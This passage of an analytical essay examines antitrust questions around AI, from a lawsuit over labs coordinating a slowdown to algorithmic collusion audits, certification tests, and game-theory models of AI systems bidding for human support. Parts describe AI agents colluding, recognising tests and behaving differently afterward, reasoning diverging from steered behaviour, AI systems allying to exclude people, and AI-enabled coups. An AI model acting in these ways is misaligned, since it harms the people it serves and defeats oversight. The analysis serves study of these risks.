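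The complaint also cites the companies' own statements about antitrust law as evidence. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers argue that the companies therefore knew they were coordinating and went ahead without a waiver or an agency order to slow down.

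Public signals alone have failed before as proof of an agreement. In October 2008 the chief executive of AirTran told investors that his airline would prefer to follow a competitor in charging for a first checked bag. Within three weeks Delta announced such a fee and AirTran matched it. Courts ruled for both airlines because passengers couldn't show that the two had agreed. Lehane's statement gives the AI subscribers stronger evidence, since it refers to direct contact. But they will still have to show that the developers agreed on how fast to release products, because companies can work together on safety without doing so.

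An agreement to hold back technology can be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Faster progress would have helped the public in that case, whereas the AI developers argue that slower progress would help in theirs. The subscribers don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

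American courts might not accept safety as a defence from the companies. In the 1970s a professional society of engineers banned its members from bidding on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify a ban on bidding by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A joint rule on safety tests would be easier to defend, because the companies could still compete on everything else.

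The subscribers must also show that they lost something. They say slower development makes their subscriptions less valuable. But they sued less than a week after the essay, which left little time for any product to fall behind, and measuring the damage would require estimating how good the models would otherwise have become.

### The request for an exemption

AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That request goes further than the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

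Three days after the essay, Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought regulation would keep new competitors out, and an exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with each other.

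Other critics also distrust a private arrangement but want more public control. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, and she asked Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. But his clients don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

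The two sides therefore disagree about what competition does. The subscribers argue that it produces better products and keeps a closed group of companies from making decisions about safety. Ferguson worries most about losing the pressure that newcomers put on established companies. Amodei's case for coordination implies that competition makes each developer move faster than is safe, because a company that slows down alone risks falling behind. These positions can be compatible, since competition could improve products and also leave less time for testing.

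European officials are similarly split. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, has warned about the concentration of economic power and wants regulation that can quickly identify problems with AI, according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026). She seems to view rivalry more favourably than Amodei does, judging by the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them control the pace, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*.

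According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), a company that wants a waiver in Europe "has nobody to ask". Article 101 allows some agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, and they risk a fine if they are wrong.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, citing the engineers' case. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to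 challenge a plan.

The scope of any permission matters to people bargaining with developers. Developers that race each other also bid against each other for engineers, electricity and data, and a general agreement to slow down could reduce what they pay for all three. It could also give people more time to negotiate while AI systems still depend on them. A letter that let developers share safety test results, but not their hiring plans or what they pay for electricity, would preserve most of the bidding.

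## Technical remedies: outside bidders, regret audits and certification

To identify the collusive programs that Harrington would ban, computer scientists have suggested auditing the prices a program has charged or testing the program before anyone uses it. Another remedy relies on a bidder that doesn't join in the restraint, so no one needs to identify the collusive programs.

### A bidder that does not play along

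*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* calculates how much difference one such participant makes. In its model, N sellers with no supply costs offer the same product over many rounds, each choosing a price between 0 and 1 in every round. The cheapest seller gets all the customers, and sellers who tie share them. The sellers are AI agents whose strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game. Such an equilibrium can hold the price at 1, although the competitive price is close to 0.

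One seller then goes back to setting prices by hand. The model treats this person as a no-regret player, whose average profit over many rounds is about as high as the best single fixed price would have earned. If this seller was among the lower-earning half, the average lowest price falls to at most a constant times

(ln N + 1)/N.

In some equilibria the price stays at (ln N + 1)/N after the switch, so no general bound can be much lower.

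The proof also applies to bids for human support. Suppose ten equal bidders all offer 10 for support worth 100 to each of them. Together they keep 90 a round, or 9 each on average. Then one switches to no-regret bidding.

1. The switcher can't gain more than 9 a round on average. If it could, switching would have paid all along, and the bidders would not have been in equilibrium.
2. Because it has no regret, no fixed offer would have gained it more than 9 either. A fixed offer of 55 keeps 45 whenever it wins, so it could have won at most one round in five. In the other four fifths, some rival must have offered at least 55.
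3. The same calculation for every possible offer shows that the best offer averages at least 100 − 90 × (ln 10 + 1)/10, or about 70.

People gain from the threats that had kept offers low, because the other bidders now carry them out. If several bidders switch, the guarantee no longer depends on an equilibrium. With M no-regret players, the average price is at most about M/e^(M−1), whatever the other players do. The table shows both bounds as offers.

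| Number | Lowest average offer if one of this many equal bidders switches | Lowest average offer if this many bidders have no regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 34 |
| 3 | 37 | 63 |
| 5 | 53 | 92 |
| 10 | 70 | almost 100 |

This formalizes Drexler's point that collusion is fragile when one defector can break it. Laboratory evidence also supports the point. According to *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Werner, and separately Normann and Sternberg, found that prices rise as more sellers adopt AI agents, while Schauer and Schnurr found that prices can be lower in markets that mix people and AI agents than in all-human ones.

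But the effect depends on which seller switches to no-regret play. In one equilibrium, the top earner already undercuts everyone by the smallest possible step, while the other sellers use threats to hold each other at the highest price, so almost nothing changes if the top earner switches. The guarantee for a single switcher also fails if the other agents find out who has switched and settle into a new equilibrium. They then no longer have to keep a defector's earnings low to deter defection, and the price can stay near 1 however many sellers there are. AI systems bidding for human support would probably notice such a change in a rival.

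A bidder would not switch for its own profit either, since step 1 shows that it gains nothing. Someone would have to require the switch or pay for it. A government could instead send in its own bidders, but the bound for a single switcher applies only to a bidder already in the equilibrium. Two no-regret newcomers would guarantee people an average of 34, provided that each could use all the support on offer and valued it at 100. A public agency that valued the support at 30 would never push offers above 30.

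The guarantees also become useful only after many rounds. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a standard method that makes an action more likely the better it would have done so far. With k actions and gains of up to h, the method's average regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For ten possible offers and gains of up to 90, this bound is about 27 after 100 rounds and just under 3 after 10,000. In a contest with only a few rounds, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful.

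### Auditing a record of offers

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose judging a pricing program by what it did, regardless of its owner's intent. They doubt that inspectors could learn much from a neural network's code, or that simulated tests could cover more than a fraction of the situations it will meet. Instead, the program would keep a log while in use, and the log would be audited. A firm whose log failed the audit would break the rule even if it had never agreed to anything with a rival.

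The audit measures regret, and the kind of regret matters. Ordinary regret compares a bidder's average gain with what it would have gained by always making the single offer that was best in hindsight. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is a stricter measure of how much more the bidder would have gained by consistently replacing each offer amount with a better one, for example by offering 11 every time it had offered 10.

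The table shows four rounds for bidder A, which values the support at 100. In the first two rounds, A ties with its rival, winning one coin toss and losing the other.

| Round | A's offer | Rival's offer | A's gain | Gain from always offering 11 | Gain from always offering 56 | Gain from replacing 10 with 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 89 | 44 | 89 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 89 | 44 | 89 |
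| 3 | 56 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 4 | 56 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Average | | | 44.5 | 44.5 | 44 | 66.5 |

A outbids its rival in rounds 3 and 4 but holds back in rounds 1 and 2, perhaps because those rounds concern a region where the two have stopped competing. No fixed offer would have done better than A did, so its ordinary regret is zero. Its calibrated regret is 66.5 − 44.5 = 22 a round, showing that it held back. Hartline and colleagues require low calibrated regret because of a similar example, in which a seller competes only for customers it knows won't pay much.

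If every bidder's calibrated regret falls towards zero, offers approach the competitive benchmark. Low ordinary regret guarantees much less, since two bidders can both have it and still leave people with an average of 34.

An auditor of ordinary sellers has to estimate what other prices would have earned. Hartline and colleagues therefore require a program to try every price at random now and then and to log the probabilities. If a price had a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, the auditor multiplies its result by 100. The program passes if its estimated regret, plus a margin of error, is at most twice the permitted level. With ten possible prices, each with at least a 1 per cent chance, and a permitted regret of 5 per cent of the highest price, their formula guarantees a reliable verdict, at 95 per cent confidence, after nearly 7 billion rounds. A later version of the test, in *Regulation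 of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), lets a program avoid some prices altogether, but uses a worst-case estimate of what they would have earned.

People selling their support would need far less data, because they receive all the offers and can see which others would have won. But they wouldn't know how much the bidder values their support. An auditor similarly doesn't know a seller's costs, so the proposed audit gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by assuming the plausible cost that makes its regret smallest.

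A regret audit can miss collusion if it gives sellers the benefit of the doubt about their costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers that settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.10, its estimated regret was 0.012, twice the example limit of 0.006. If the auditor also considered a cost of 0.30 plausible, the estimate fell to 0.003 and the seller passed.

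Bidder A could not escape the audit so easily, because its offer of 56 shows that the support is worth about that much to it. Even at the valuation most favourable to A, its calibrated regret is about 11 a round. But if both bidders had offered 10 every round, each could say that the support was worth only 12 to it, and its regret would be zero. The audit is therefore good at catching bidders that hold back some of the time, but weak against bidders that have never competed. To catch those, people would need outside evidence of what the support is worth, such as what the bidder earns from it.

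In effect, the audit requires a program to ignore its rivals' reactions, which Turner thought no court could order a firm to do. Hartline and colleagues see a problem even with a program that plans well if it considers how rivals will respond later, because it may then stop choosing its best reply to the current round. It is unclear how a general AI agent would comply, since planning ahead is a large part of its value.

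### High prices without threats

Passing the audit doesn't prove that the market is competitive, because one seller can have no regret while prices stay high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers in a market where the cheaper one gets every customer. One uses a no-regret algorithm. The other draws its price at random from a fixed distribution, whatever its rival does, so it can't make threats. When the second seller chooses the most profitable distribution, the average price is about 2/e, or 74 per cent, of the monopoly price, and the two earn nearly equal profits.

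In the bidding example, the random bidder would offer 10 in about 37 per cent of rounds and various amounts up to 67 in the rest. It can choose the probabilities so that the learning bidder gains about 33 a round from any offer between 11 and 67, and slightly more from 11 than from the others. The learning bidder therefore settles on 11 and wins whenever the random bidder offers 10. The random bidder wins the other rounds and also gains about 33 a round on average, while people get about 34.

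If the learner has low calibrated regret, neither bidder can gain noticeably by changing strategy. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that threats are not necessary for algorithmic collusion. Douglas and colleagues' programs colluded without being able to observe their rivals. Both findings suggest that a law banning only threats or the use of rivals' prices would miss some collusion.

Hartline and colleagues reply to the result that the audit would still catch the random bidder if it covered both bidders. Against a rival that always offers 11, offering 12 in every round would have gained 88, so the random bidder's regret is about 55. It could never have actually gained 88, because the learner would have responded with higher offers, but the audit doesn't account for such responses. Hartline and colleagues also point out that two sellers can't both have vanishing calibrated regret while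 charging supracompetitive prices.

An auditor who found low calibrated regret for every bidder, at valuations known to be right, could therefore conclude that people were getting roughly the competitive offer. Finding it for only one bidder would tell the auditor little about the offers people received. High regret would show that a bidder had passed up gains, but the cause might be poor design. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the paper, says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", which has not been illegal. In the same article, Hartline proposes banning every pricing algorithm that lacks the no-swap-regret property. That would be defensible for shops, which can easily obtain suitable software, but imposing it on AI systems bidding for human support would require someone with power over all of them.

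### Certifying agents before use

An audit needs a long record, and people may accept poor offers before that record is complete. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, argues that AI agents should have to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. Its evidence comes from experiments with a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues. Two copies of the model started near the competitive price of 1.47 and averaged 1.67 over 300 rounds, capturing 44 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

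When the instructions also told the sellers to avoid collusion, the average price rose to 1.90, and adding a definition of a cartel raised it to 2.07. The sellers became worse at making money but no more competitive. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4 and overshot in Keppo and colleagues' tests of GPT-5-mini, so their effect depends heavily on the model.

The experiments also tested whether an inspector could detect collusion by reading a model's written reasoning. The researchers found 50 moments in earlier runs after which expected profits rose sharply and 50 after which they fell. They used the model's internal activity at those moments to derive a direction associated with collusion, then pushed the model along it, or the opposite way, as it wrote. The strongest push towards competition brought the price down to 1.49, while the strongest push towards collusion raised the sellers'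 share of the profit gap to 78 per cent. But a separate model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent however the first model was pushed, and a panel of seven models did no better.

This shows that a model's written reasoning may not match its behaviour after someone has tampered with its internal activity. It is weaker evidence about untouched models, whose reasoning did look more collusive when they were instructed to collude. Still, a firm could tamper with a model in this way, so a certifier couldn't rely on the written reasoning alone.

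The position paper records several objections, including that simple simulated markets exaggerate the danger because real markets have uncertain demand and changing competitors. It replies that real markets also have features that help collusion, such as stable rivals and predictable seasons. That is true, but it doesn't settle which features matter more, and the objection gets some support from the finding that collusion collapses between Q-learning programs that are unfamiliar with each other.

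Others ask why software should face a stricter rule than managers, who may lawfully follow a competitor's prices. The reply is that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is difficult and unstable, and AI removes the difficulty. The Perth petrol stations suggest that people can collude tacitly too, though it took them years. Some think existing law is enough, but the paper argues that courts look for intent or agreement, and these agents may leave no trace of either. It also argues that market pressure is unlikely to help, because firms profit from agents that keep prices high.

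It then sets out what a certificate would require. Certifiers would keep the tests off the public internet and replace them often, so that developers couldn't train for them. They would judge agents by prices and profits, and ignore stated intentions. Profit alone would not be enough, since the sellers that charged 2.07 captured only 1 per cent of the profit gap. They would test each agent against copies of itself and against rivals known to collude or compete. A certificate would apply to fixed instructions and lapse if the owner changed them or retrained the model.

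*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, classes collusion as a separate kind of failure from conflict and failure to coordinate. Other surveys of AI risk mostly concentrate on individual systems. A certifier who tested agents one at a time could miss collusion, because a model that behaves well alone might compete less aggressively against a similar model.

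### Would a bidder behave the same outside the test?

A system that gains from competing less, and can recognise a test, has good reason to compete during the test and stop afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* accepts that this could defeat certification, and that a model's answers and reasoning might not reveal that it had recognised the test. It suggests checking the model's internal activity for signs that it believes it is being tested, then altering that activity to counter the belief. To do this, a certifier would need full access to the model, which the developer of a bidding system might refuse.

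Running many tests helps only if the system sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose it competes whenever it recognises a test and holds back otherwise. If it recognises each test with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 tests undetected. If the probability is 99.9 per cent, that chance rises to 90 per cent. Auditing real offers avoids this problem, because a bidder that competes whenever it might be audited has to compete on real offers too.

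A system might behave differently after testing even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Margins at the German filling stations took about a year to rise, so a test lasting a few weeks could have missed the increase. An agent that keeps learning, or remembers its rivals, would need periodic retesting.

People could make a certificate or a clean audit a condition of their support. This lets them enforce the rules for as long as the bidders need that support, but excluding a bidder that fails can hurt the people the penalty is meant to protect. If there are only two bidders and people exclude one, the other can offer 10 without any collusion. A fine large enough to cancel the gain from restraint would keep both bidding.

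## What the cases share, and how a contest for human support differs

The table compares the main cases so far. Many involve sellers and high prices, which correspond to bidders and low offers.

| Case | Rivals | Contests | Do rivals see each other's offers? | How alike are they? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations in Perth | A few large chains | Daily, for years | Yes | Different companies with human managers | Higher margins after a long spell of public signals |
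| German filling stations | 2 or 3 neighbours | Continuous | Yes | Unknown software | Margins up about 38% if both of two neighbours used software |
| Sellers in Calvano and colleagues | 2 | About 850,000 | Yes | Identical programs | 85% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit |
| Bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz | 2 | 1,000,000 | No | Identical programs | Seller received 0.24 instead of 0.95 |
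| Employers in Dawid and colleagues | 2 | 500,000 | In one version only | Identical programs | Wages near 5.2 or near 19.6, depending on the training method |
| GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues | 2 | 300 | Yes | Same model | 55% to nearly all of the profit gap |
| GPT-4 bidders in Fish and colleagues | 2 | 300 | Lowest winning bid only | Same model | Seller received 77% or 99% of the item's value |
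| Pairs of sellers in Keppo and colleagues | 2 | Up to 1,000 | Yes, or only one of them | Same or different | Prices 0 to 22% above the competitive level |
| Sellers in Lee | 4 | 200 | Yes | Same or different models | 79% of the profit gap for four Claude sellers, 2% for one of each model |
| German spectrum auction | 4 | One auction | Yes | Two evenly matched leaders | Last bids in the second round |
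| Baseball clubs | 26 | Yearly, for three winters | Partly | Similar businesses | Pay about 15% lower in 1987, with some explicit coordination |
| Britain and France courting the Haudenosaunee | 2 | About 50 years | Partly | Rival empires | Competition until France lost |

Restraint was most common among a few rivals who met often. The baseball clubs were a large group that also held back, but they had meetings, phone calls and a shared record of offers. Still, the number of rivals doesn't reliably predict restraint. Programs in Dawid and colleagues' simulation paid nearly competitive wages once there were four or five employers, while Lee's four Claude sellers captured most of the possible gain from restraint.

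Seeing the lowest bid that would have won made Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs compete, but it did not have this effect on all of the GPT-4 bidders. One possible reason is that a language model has no outdated estimates to correct and may treat the figure as information about its rival.

The rival that does most to keep prices high often earns less than the others. Fish and colleagues paired a seller whose instructions stressed profit with one whose instructions mentioned undercutting. The first seller charged less than it would have against a copy of itself, but it still charged more than its rival and earned less. Lee found the same pattern between Gemini and DeepSeek and connected it to an old theory of price leadership, in which followers sell just below the leader's price and take its customers. A bidder that offered less than its rivals would likewise win less support, which would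 give it a reason to raise its offers.

Rivals can also avoid competing by dividing the market. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language models chose how much to produce of two goods. Without communicating, each model withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply, much as the German phone companies divided the spectrum.

In most of the simulations, each round is worth the same, and the customers are a formula that cannot bargain or form alliances. No seller can shut out another for good, and the sellers always need customers. A contest for human support could differ in all these ways.

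### One decisive prize

Suppose that restraint normally leaves the bidders 90 a round to share, as in the original bidding example, but that this round is worth K times as much. There are n bidders with discount factor d. A bidder that holds back expects 90K/n now and 90/n in each later round. One that outbids the others gets nearly 90K now and nothing afterwards. Restraint holds if

90K/n + (90/n) × d/(1 − d) ≥ 90K, that is, if K(n − 1) ≤ d/(1 − d).

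When K = 1, this is the usual condition, d ≥ 1 − 1/n. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 9 for two bidders, 4.5 for three and 2.25 for five, and restraint fails once K exceeds that value.

Those figures may understate how stable restraint is. If the discount factor d reflects only an interest rate of r per round, d/(1 − d) equals 1/r. At 10 per cent a year, a prize would have to be worth more than ten years of ordinary bidding to break restraint between two bidders, however often they met.

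Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, derived the general form of this condition for firms whose demand rises and falls. The temptation to undercut depends on current demand, while the punishment depends on average future demand, so collusion is hardest to sustain in a boom. Firms can still collude in a boom by cutting their prices just enough to remove the temptation.

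Bidders could do the same by raising their offers part of the way. If K is 20, the two bidders together would gain 1,800 from full restraint. They can sustain an arrangement in which they keep 810 of that between them and people get the other 990 on top of the reserve offer.

| K, for two bidders with d = 0.9 | Most that bidders can keep | People's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450 of 450 | 0% |
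| 10 | 810 of 900 | 10% |
| 20 | 810 of 1,800 | 55% |
| 90 | 810 of 8,100 | 90% |

This requires both bidders to settle on the same intermediate offer. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can only collude fully or compete fully. When demand is high, their collusion collapses completely. It also breaks down at a lower level of demand than if they could collude partially, because they have less future profit to lose.

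The historical evidence is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to railway price wars in the 1880s, a price war among American carmakers in the 1950s, and cement prices, which tended to fall in booms. A later study of manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, but it did find that prices moved against the business cycle more strongly in high-margin industries, as the theory predicts.

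If the winner can shut its rivals out for good, they can't punish it later for outbidding them. Even a small prize is then enough to make restraint fail, and the bidders should offer close to everything the support is worth to them. But a winner with no rivals left has little reason to keep its promises, so people would need to receive what they were promised before giving their support.

Bidders might still hold offers down for years before such a contest. Suppose that after each ordinary round, the next round has probability h of being the decisive one, in which everyone will compete. Two bidders with discount factor d can keep offers low until then if d(1 − h) ≥ 1/2. If d is 0.9, h can be as high as 44 per cent. A long record of low offers would therefore not prove that people will get a low offer in the decisive round.

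Some AI systems might not need the threat of later punishment. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents may be able to read each other's source code and act on what they find. They cite a 2004 result by Tennenholtz that this can make cooperation stable even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In the bidding example, each system could submit a program that offers 10 if its rival's program is identical and 100 otherwise. Neither could then gain by submitting a different program, because it would face an offer of 100. This works only if each system can confirm that the code it reads is the code its rival will run. If they can, even a decisive prize might not make them compete.

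### Two against one

AI systems might form an alliance instead of silently holding back. In one example, system A, system B and people compete for a prize worth 90, and any two of them can win it together and exclude the third. The table shows one possible series of offers.

| Offer | A gets | B gets | People get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree to share equally | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| People offer A a better deal | 55 | 0 | 35 |
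| B offers people a better deal | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| A offers B a better deal | 40 | 50 | 0 |

Each new deal benefits both of its partners, and the party left out can always propose another, so no division ends the process. A stable division would have to give each pair at least the 90 it could win by itself, which adds up to at least 270 across the three pairs. That sum counts every party twice, so the three parties would need at least 135 between them, and they have only 90. Economists say such a game has an empty core.

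This supports the commenter in the AI safety debate who saw people as a possible ally, not just a common threat. Neither system has a lasting reason to prefer the other to people. But a deal between people and one system is just as unstable, and the bargaining stops once any pair acts on its agreement. If A and B can agree and act within seconds, a better offer from people may come too late.

The result changes if the systems doubt that people will keep their word. Suppose A and B trust each other completely, but each thinks people will keep their word with probability t. Even an offer of the whole 90 is worth only 90t to either system. If t is 0.4, that is 36, less than the 45 each gets from an equal split, so people can't break up the alliance. In general, the alliance is safe from people's offers if t is 1/2 or less. The same calculation applies if people keep their word but are too weak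 to ensure victory, with t as the probability that their side wins.

Whether people can break up an alliance between AI systems depends on how much the systems trust people compared with each other. If each system thinks people will keep their word with probability t and the other system will with probability u, people can break up an equal alliance only if t is greater than u/2. If u is 0.6, a t above 0.3 is enough. Systems that could read each other's code might raise u close to 1, and Hadfield and Koh note that humans can't make this kind of commitment. People could raise t by delivering part of their offer in advance.

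### Buying the support of a divided group

A bidder may also get support cheaply by playing people off against each other, whether or not it has a rival. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) uses the example of three neighbours who own a green area and vote on selling it to a developer for a very low price, with two yes votes enough to approve the sale. Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour 10. The developer promises each of them 0.01 for a yes vote, plus another 10 if that vote is decisive.

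| Yes votes from the other two | Neighbour's result from voting no | Neighbour's result from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −10 | −9.99 |

Voting yes is slightly better in every case, so all three vote yes. No single vote then decides the outcome, and the developer pays 0.03 in total for a decision that costs the neighbours 30. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because each voter would still gain by breaking a promise to vote no.

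Outright bribes are illegal, but Dal Bó notes that a government can make similar offers by promising public projects to legislators' districts. An AI company seeking permission for data centres could try the same approach by promising local investment.

The developer's cost depends heavily on the rules. The table applies Dal Bó's results to this example.

| Rule | Least the developer must spend |
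|---|---|
| Payments can depend on how everyone votes | Almost 0 |
| Payments can depend only on the neighbour's own vote | 20 |
| The ballot is secret, so payments can depend only on the result | 20 |
| Votes are public, and each yes vote costs the neighbour 4 in reputation | 12 |
| The neighbours can switch to unanimity if all three agree | 10 |
| Any one neighbour can switch the vote to unanimity | 30 |
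| Approval requires all three votes | 30 |

The neighbours could do even better by signing a binding contract under which anyone who votes yes pays those who vote no. This could raise the price to everything the developer stands to gain. Requiring a unanimous vote also protects them, but in a large group it would let one person block a deal everyone else wanted.

A second bidder may not solve the problem. Dal Bó finds that free capture disappears when several parties offer bribes, but can survive if entering the contest costs even a little. In *Vote Buying*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2004) model two rival vote buyers and find that the one with the larger budget wins at negligible cost if voters care only about the outcome. Competition between AI systems might therefore bring people little if one system is clearly richer than the other.

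Exclusive contracts exploit what people expect of each other. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley analysed them in 1991, and Segal and Whinston extended the analysis in 2000. Suppose three towns can each supply electricity that is worth 100 to system A and to its rival, B. Each town's reserve offer is 10. B will enter the region only if at least two towns are free to deal with it. If B does, competition gives every free town 90 more than its reserve offer. A offers each town a bonus of 1 for agreeing to deal only with A.

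A town that expects both others to sign will sign too, because B will stay away whatever the town does and a bonus of 1 is better than nothing. If it expects at least one of them to refuse, it does better by refusing. The towns can therefore end up with a total of 3 or 270, depending only on what they expect. Landeo and Spier, in *Naked Exclusion*, tested contracts of this kind in a laboratory. They explain that when the seller must treat all buyers alike, the buyers face a coordination game, and exclusion occurs when they fail to coordinate on the outcome they prefer.

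A can improve its chances by making different offers to different towns. If it paid two towns 91 each, both would sign whatever they expected the others to do, and A would still keep 88 of the 270 it gains by keeping B out. It can pay far less by approaching the towns one at a time. The first town knows that if it refuses, A can still profitably keep B out by paying the other two 91 each, so it accepts 1. The second town knows that A could likewise pay the third 91, so it also accepts 1. A now has the two contracts it needs, at a total cost of 2, and the third town gets nothing above its reserve offer.

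The towns could prevent this by agreeing, before A approached any of them, to negotiate together. Antitrust law may forbid independent contractors from doing the same.

### When bidders stop needing people

Offers can also fall because AI systems have found a substitute for what people provide. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. That dependence spreads power through society, but Forethought expects sufficiently advanced AI to end it.

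No bidder will pay people more than a machine would cost for the same work. If a machine can replace support worth 100 at a cost of 30, full competition raises the offer to people to about 30. If the machine costs 5 and people will accept no less than 10, they get no acceptable offer. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would also have to become much more capable before they could do every human job.

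Votes and legal permission seem harder to replace because the law lets only people grant them, but the law depends on soldiers and officials to enforce it. Forethought describes a head of state who replaces those soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, and the leader could later replace the human allies who had helped. People could still have the right to vote, but nobody would have to respect the result.

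To prevent this, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A leader would then still need other people's cooperation, though not necessarily that of ordinary citizens.

People might receive their best offers shortly before bidders stop needing their support. If that need halves every round, then under the earlier condition for shrinking gains, two bidders can't sustain restraint at any discount factor below 1, so they would compete now.

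### Telling these causes apart

Collusion, a divided group of sellers and falling need can all produce an offer of 10. It would help to distinguish them if we measured how much the support is worth to the bidders and whether a bidder could have gained in the same round by offering more.

| Cause of low offers | Does the winner keep most of the value? | Could a bidder have gained at once by offering more? |
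|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Yes | Yes |
| Divided people | Yes | No |
| Falling need | No | No |

Under collusion, a bidder could win all the support by offering slightly more than its rival. This is true even when the bidders are programs that make no threats and have simply failed to find the better offer. By contrast, the developer in Dal Bó's example would gain nothing by paying more, since the neighbours already vote yes. Once two towns have signed exclusive contracts, B can't profit from a higher offer either. If need has fallen, a higher offer would cost more than the support is worth.

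Other evidence could confirm the diagnosis. If division kept offers low, they should rise when people start to bargain together. If collusion kept them low, they should rise when an independent bidder arrives. Contracts that forbid people to deal with a rival, or payments that depend on what other people accept, would also point to division. If need is falling, offers should follow the cost of the machines that replace people and fall even where there is only one bidder. The baseball clubs' growing revenue was a simple version of this test.

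Offers may fall for more than one reason. Suppose they drop from 100 to 10 after a machine appears that can do the same work for 30. Falling need accounts for 70 of the drop, and only the remaining 20 could be due to collusion or division.
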